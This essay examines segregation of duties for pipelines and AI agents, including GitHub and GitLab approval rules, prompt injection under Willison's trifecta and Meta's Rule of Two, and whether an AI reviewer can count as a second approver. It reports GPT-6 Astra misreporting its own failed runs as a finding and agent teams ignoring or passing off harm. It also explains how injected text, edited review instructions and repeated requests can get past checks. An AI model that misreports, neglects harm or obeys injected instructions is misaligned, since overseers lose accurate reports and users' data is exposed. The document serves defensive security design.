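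In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the clause covering unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, applies only if the access or theft "results in death or bodily injury". If an employee copied a laboratory's best model and sold it, that clause would not require the laboratory to report the theft until someone died or was injured as a result.

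## Service accounts and AI agents as holders of conflicting permissions

A program uses a service account to log in to other systems. A laboratory's build pipeline, the program that turns source code into a finished release, usually has one. The pipeline reads the code, runs the tests, signs the result and uploads it, so a single account may hold every permission that the release process divides among Quentin, Rosa, Samir and Tess.

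Rules written for people tend to miss a pipeline that can both sign and upload files. A scan matches accounts to employees and sets aside those that match nobody, including the pipeline's. Reporting the pipeline itself as a violator would not help much, because the danger comes from people who could use it to steal weights. An engineer who can edit its script, or anyone who can read its password, can use it to sign and upload any file, even if their own account can do neither.

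Permission to start the pipeline is much weaker. If the script and its inputs are fixed, whoever starts the pipeline gets only the release that the script would have produced anyway.

### Adding software to the scan

The scan can treat control of a program as a permission that yields others. In the notation used earlier, {edit pipeline script} → publish. More generally, if *S(u)* is the set of service accounts and agents that person *u* can direct, the scan should start from

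*P(u)* ∪ *P(s)* for every *s* in *S(u)*

and repeat the step until nothing new appears, because one pipeline may control another.

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Suppose a firm has three engineers, a pipeline, and a coding agent called Helper. The firm's rules say that nobody may both write code and publish a release, and that two people, including the author, must agree to every change.

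| Account | Permissions | Who can direct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uma | Write, approve | Uma |
| Viktor | Write, approve | Viktor |
| Wendy | Write, edit pipeline script | Wendy |
| Helper | Write, approve | Uma |
| Pipeline | Sign, publish | Wendy |

The five accounts have no conflicts when tested one at a time. Once the scan adds the pipeline's permissions to Wendy's, it finds she can both write code and publish it. The firm could fix this by requiring a colleague to approve any change to the script.

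Uma's conflict is harder to find. She can write a change and tell Helper to approve it, and software that compares account names will count two approvers. Adding Helper's permissions to hers doesn't reveal the problem, because she already has them. To check a two-person rule, the scan has to count people instead of accounts. Six pairs of accounts could write and approve a change between them, and Uma directs both accounts in one of those pairs, her own and Helper's.

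If the whole team can direct Helper, all three pairs that include it fail, because whoever writes a change could also have told Helper to approve it. An agent that everyone can direct therefore adds no second person to a static count. A dynamic check can sometimes accept Helper's approval if the system records who directed it each time. Viktor's change could then pass if Uma had asked Helper to approve it.

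### Linking an agent to the person behind it

Code-hosting sites have started to keep such records. When somebody asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to write a change, GitHub lets that person approve the result but doesn't count the approval towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it too. GitHub's instructions apply this rule to whoever asked Copilot to create the change. They don't cover a colleague who later tells Copilot to revise it and then approves the revision, so a firm should try that with a test account.

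GitLab names the human as the author of a change even when an agent made the request. GitLab bars people from approving their own changes, and its *Composite Identity* gives this segregation of duties as a reason for naming the human.

GitLab also limits what the agent can reach. It issues a single token that represents both the agent and the person who started it, and, as GitLab (2025) explained when it introduced the idea, it refuses access unless both are entitled to it. When Helper works for Uma, it can use only

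*P*(Helper) ∩ *P*(Uma)

which can't exceed what Uma already has. Directing the agent then gives her no new permissions, although she could still use it as a second approver if the site counted its approvals.

Scheduled jobs are an exception. GitLab's *Composite identity* notes that they run with no human user, so the scan must identify who can edit the job. Another exception, added in GitLab 18.2, lets administrators allow chosen service accounts to bypass approval rules for tasks such as automated version updates. Anyone who can direct an exempt account can merge a change alone. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* presents this as support for legitimate automation, which it often will be, but the scan should still list every exempt account and everyone who can use its token.

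Agents can also gain permissions through a project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and keys. For that reason, GitHub by default doesn't run workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run, and it tells that person to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn this approval step off. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges the risk but says that some projects may prefer faster testing. If Copilot can edit a workflow that has access to the publishing key, turning approval off may let Copilot, and whoever directs it, use that key.

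OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

### The toxic triple

An honest employee whose agent breaks none of these rules can still lose data to an outsider. AI models process instructions and ordinary text in the same stream and cannot reliably identify whose instructions they are following, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will process. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, named this attack "prompt injection".

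*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send private data out. One of Willison's examples is a tool that connected agents to GitHub. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and create changes that outsiders could see. The tool combined all three abilities, much as a badly designed role combines permissions that should be kept separate.

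A rule for the triple has to cover more than obvious permissions such as "send email". Willison points out that a tool can also leak data by loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

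- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

The last of these is broader than Willison's version because it also covers actions that send the attacker no data, such as deleting a customer's account. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or "another reliable means of validation".

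Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's email. A spam message tells it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The designer can break the attack in any of three places:

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the attacker lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A way to give it instructions |
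| Private data | It works in a test environment with nothing sensitive | Anything worth stealing |
| External action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | A way to get the data out |

### A deceived agent and a dishonest employee

The triple is a toxic combination of three permissions, so the ordinary test, *T* ⊆ *P\**, finds it. But segregation of duties mainly guards against a holder who might choose to do harm, while the rule against the triple guards against a holder that somebody else might deceive. A firm needs to test for both the triple and conflicting duties, because an agent may have one without the other. An agent that can raise and approve payments but reads only trusted text passes Meta's rule and breaks the firm's segregation rule, while an agent with the whole triple may hold no pair of duties that an accountant would object to.

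If Farah raises payments and George approves them, a thief has to corrupt both. Splitting an AI email assistant's permissions between two agents may not give the same protection. Suppose one agent reads incoming mail and passes a summary to the other, which can search the inbox and send replies. An attacker's instruction in an email may survive in the summary, and the second agent may obey it. The split protects the firm only if what passes between the agents can't carry an instruction. For example, the first agent might send only a date and a choice from a fixed list.

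### Objections to the Rule of Two

An obvious objection is that the most useful agents need all three properties, and Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule. The rule does let an agent browse the web and then, in the same session, lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent must not regain that ability during the session, because any malicious text it read on the web is still in its memory.

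Filters that detect malicious instructions would be less restrictive. Willison distrusts them because vendors advertise catching, say, 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of success. A filter is still useful as an extra layer because it could stop many casual attackers. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog post about Meta's article, welcomes the growing popularity of hard boundaries and complains that only a few months earlier AI laboratories and app developers were still saying that prompt injection could be fixed.

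The strength of the boundary depends on the details. If a trusted sender's account is hacked, the assistant will trust the attacker's message. The limit also applies only within one session, the same weakness that let Farah log in twice. An agent can read a web page in one session and save notes that include a hidden instruction. In the next session, with private data and external access, it treats the notes as its own work. Meta suggests filtering an agent's sources by author, which would help if the filter treated the notes as no more trustworthy than the page they came from.

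Human approval also has limits, and Meta warns that a user may confirm an action blindly. As on Julia's approval screen, the details the user sees should come from the email itself, not from the agent's description of it.

Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. The rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that satisfies it could still wipe a database with no attacker involved. The rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

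### When a site counts an AI's approval

In September 2026 GitHub began letting Copilot's approval of a pull request count towards the required number of approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new edit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a human's.

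A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement doesn't exclude those changes from Copilot's approvals. If a project requires one approval and the site accepts Copilot's, Uma could ask Copilot for a change, have Copilot approve it, and merge it without a colleague seeing it. An auditor should check whether a project's settings allow this.

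According to GitHub, Copilot reads a project's written review instructions from the branch under review. Engineers can therefore test new instructions before adopting them, but an engineer can also delete the line about security checks in the same change that needs checking. Qodo, which sells a competing product, warns reviewers to watch for this in *GitHub Copilot code review*. Administrators can leave the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, but there are several such files, including AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md.

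GitLab is more cautious. Its assistant, Duo, approves a change when it has no comments, but GitLab's *Code Review Flow* says this approval doesn't count towards required approvals. *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, a proposal on GitLab's site, would let each project decide. Guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice treats Copilot's comments as advice that doesn't replace the existing approval process.

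Anthropic applies extra review rules to repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. To keep engineers productive under these rules, in 2025 it used Claude to "augment" its review of routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Claude made it quicker to recheck minor updates to changes that had already passed review.

That is a modest role, and Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude replaced a required reviewer. But somebody has to decide which updates are minor. If the author decides, she can get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful line as a "minor update". A program could sort updates by the files they touch, but even a one-character edit can disable a check, so any update to a short list of files should always go back to a human.

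### Evidence that agents in teams check less

An AI reviewer is useful as a second check only if it notices what the author missed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents look after the safety of a system they build together. The study compared a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders), all running on the same model. It repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's models, running each arrangement about 30 times.

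In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 in the test, and nobody else, would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

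With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the other two models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm can't predict a team's behavior from one task or from tests of a single agent.

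Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, excused it or left it to another agent. On average across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same adjustment explained little of the gap in the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so they can't be sure that the lack of checking caused the gap.

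The results on review are the most relevant to anyone hoping to use an agent as an approver. No form of review reliably closed the gap, whether by a separate reviewer for each coder, by fellow coders, or by the manager, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Giving one agent responsibility for safety worked better. Adding a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

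That remedy is hard to reconcile with segregation of duties, because the safety lead could also edit any file. An agent with that power can fix a problem quickly, but if an attacker deceives it, no other agent is clearly responsible for noticing. A firm might instead let the lead block a release and have a coder make the repairs, although the study did not test that arrangement.

None of the agents had instructions to cause harm, so the study measures how well they notice a bad trade-off. It doesn't test whether they would catch Uma hiding something, but it does give a reason not to count two agents as two careful checkers.

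### Favouring their own work

An AI reviewer might also be too lenient with work like its own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work (Hong, 2026). None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. If that preference carries over to code, a model may too easily approve a change that another copy of it wrote. The tasks come from one small organisation, though, and did not include approving a colleague's code.

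An earlier round of the tests shows how an error can pass from author to reviewer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human or software reviewer who read only the report might find it consistent, and would need the settings and the failed runs to see what went wrong.

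### What would make the second check independent

Giving the reviewer a different instruction is the easiest option. It can change what an agent looks for, and a clear assignment can make a large difference, as it did for the safety lead. But the safety-focused reviewers had different instructions too and did not reliably help. A new instruction also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, so telling it to act as a security expert may not help if it doesn't know that a certain function is unsafe.

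Review by a different model is more promising, because that model may have learned different things. Qodo argues for keeping review separate from the tool that writes the code, which is plausible, but Qodo sells such a review tool. Every team in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues used a single model, so the results can't show whether using a different one helps.

A firm can measure how often two models miss the same faults. Suppose it plants 200 faults in old code and asks two models to find them, and each misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 2 of the same faults. If both miss 12, the second model misses 60% of the faults the first misses, and the pair misses 6% of all faults instead of 1%. Two models from one developer might do worse than two from different developers, and the firm can use this test to check. It should repeat the test whenever either model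 changes.

Even a pair with no shared mistakes could be under one person's control. If Wendy can edit the reviewing model's instructions or settings, then {edit reviewer settings} → approve, and she holds its permission to approve every change. SLSA's condition for a "trusted robot", that no single person can influence its identity or code, makes equal sense for a robot reviewer. The author should not be able to choose the model, instruct it, or keep asking until it agrees. If a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching a bad change on each attempt, ten attempts give the author a 65% chance of approval. A colleague would probably get suspicious long before the tenth request. The software should therefore record every refusal and send the change to a person after the first.

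The strictest position is that the second person must be human. A human approver can be fired, can ask why a request is necessary, and doesn't take instructions from the requester's settings file. Meta still prefers human approval and ordinary software limits for agents with the full triple, though it is researching "oversight agents" that might take over. The case for oversight agents is strongest where requests are so frequent that people stop reading them, because even an imperfect program could then catch more than a human approver does.

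An AI approval can reasonably count as a check against ordinary mistakes in changes that a firm can reverse, if the firm has measured what the AI reviewer misses and whoever wrote the change can't control the reviewer. That reasoning doesn't extend to deliberate theft, because the two-person rule is meant to make a thief find a willing partner. When Karim asks for access to the weights, a model could compare his reason with his recent work and point out anything odd, but a colleague should still decide.
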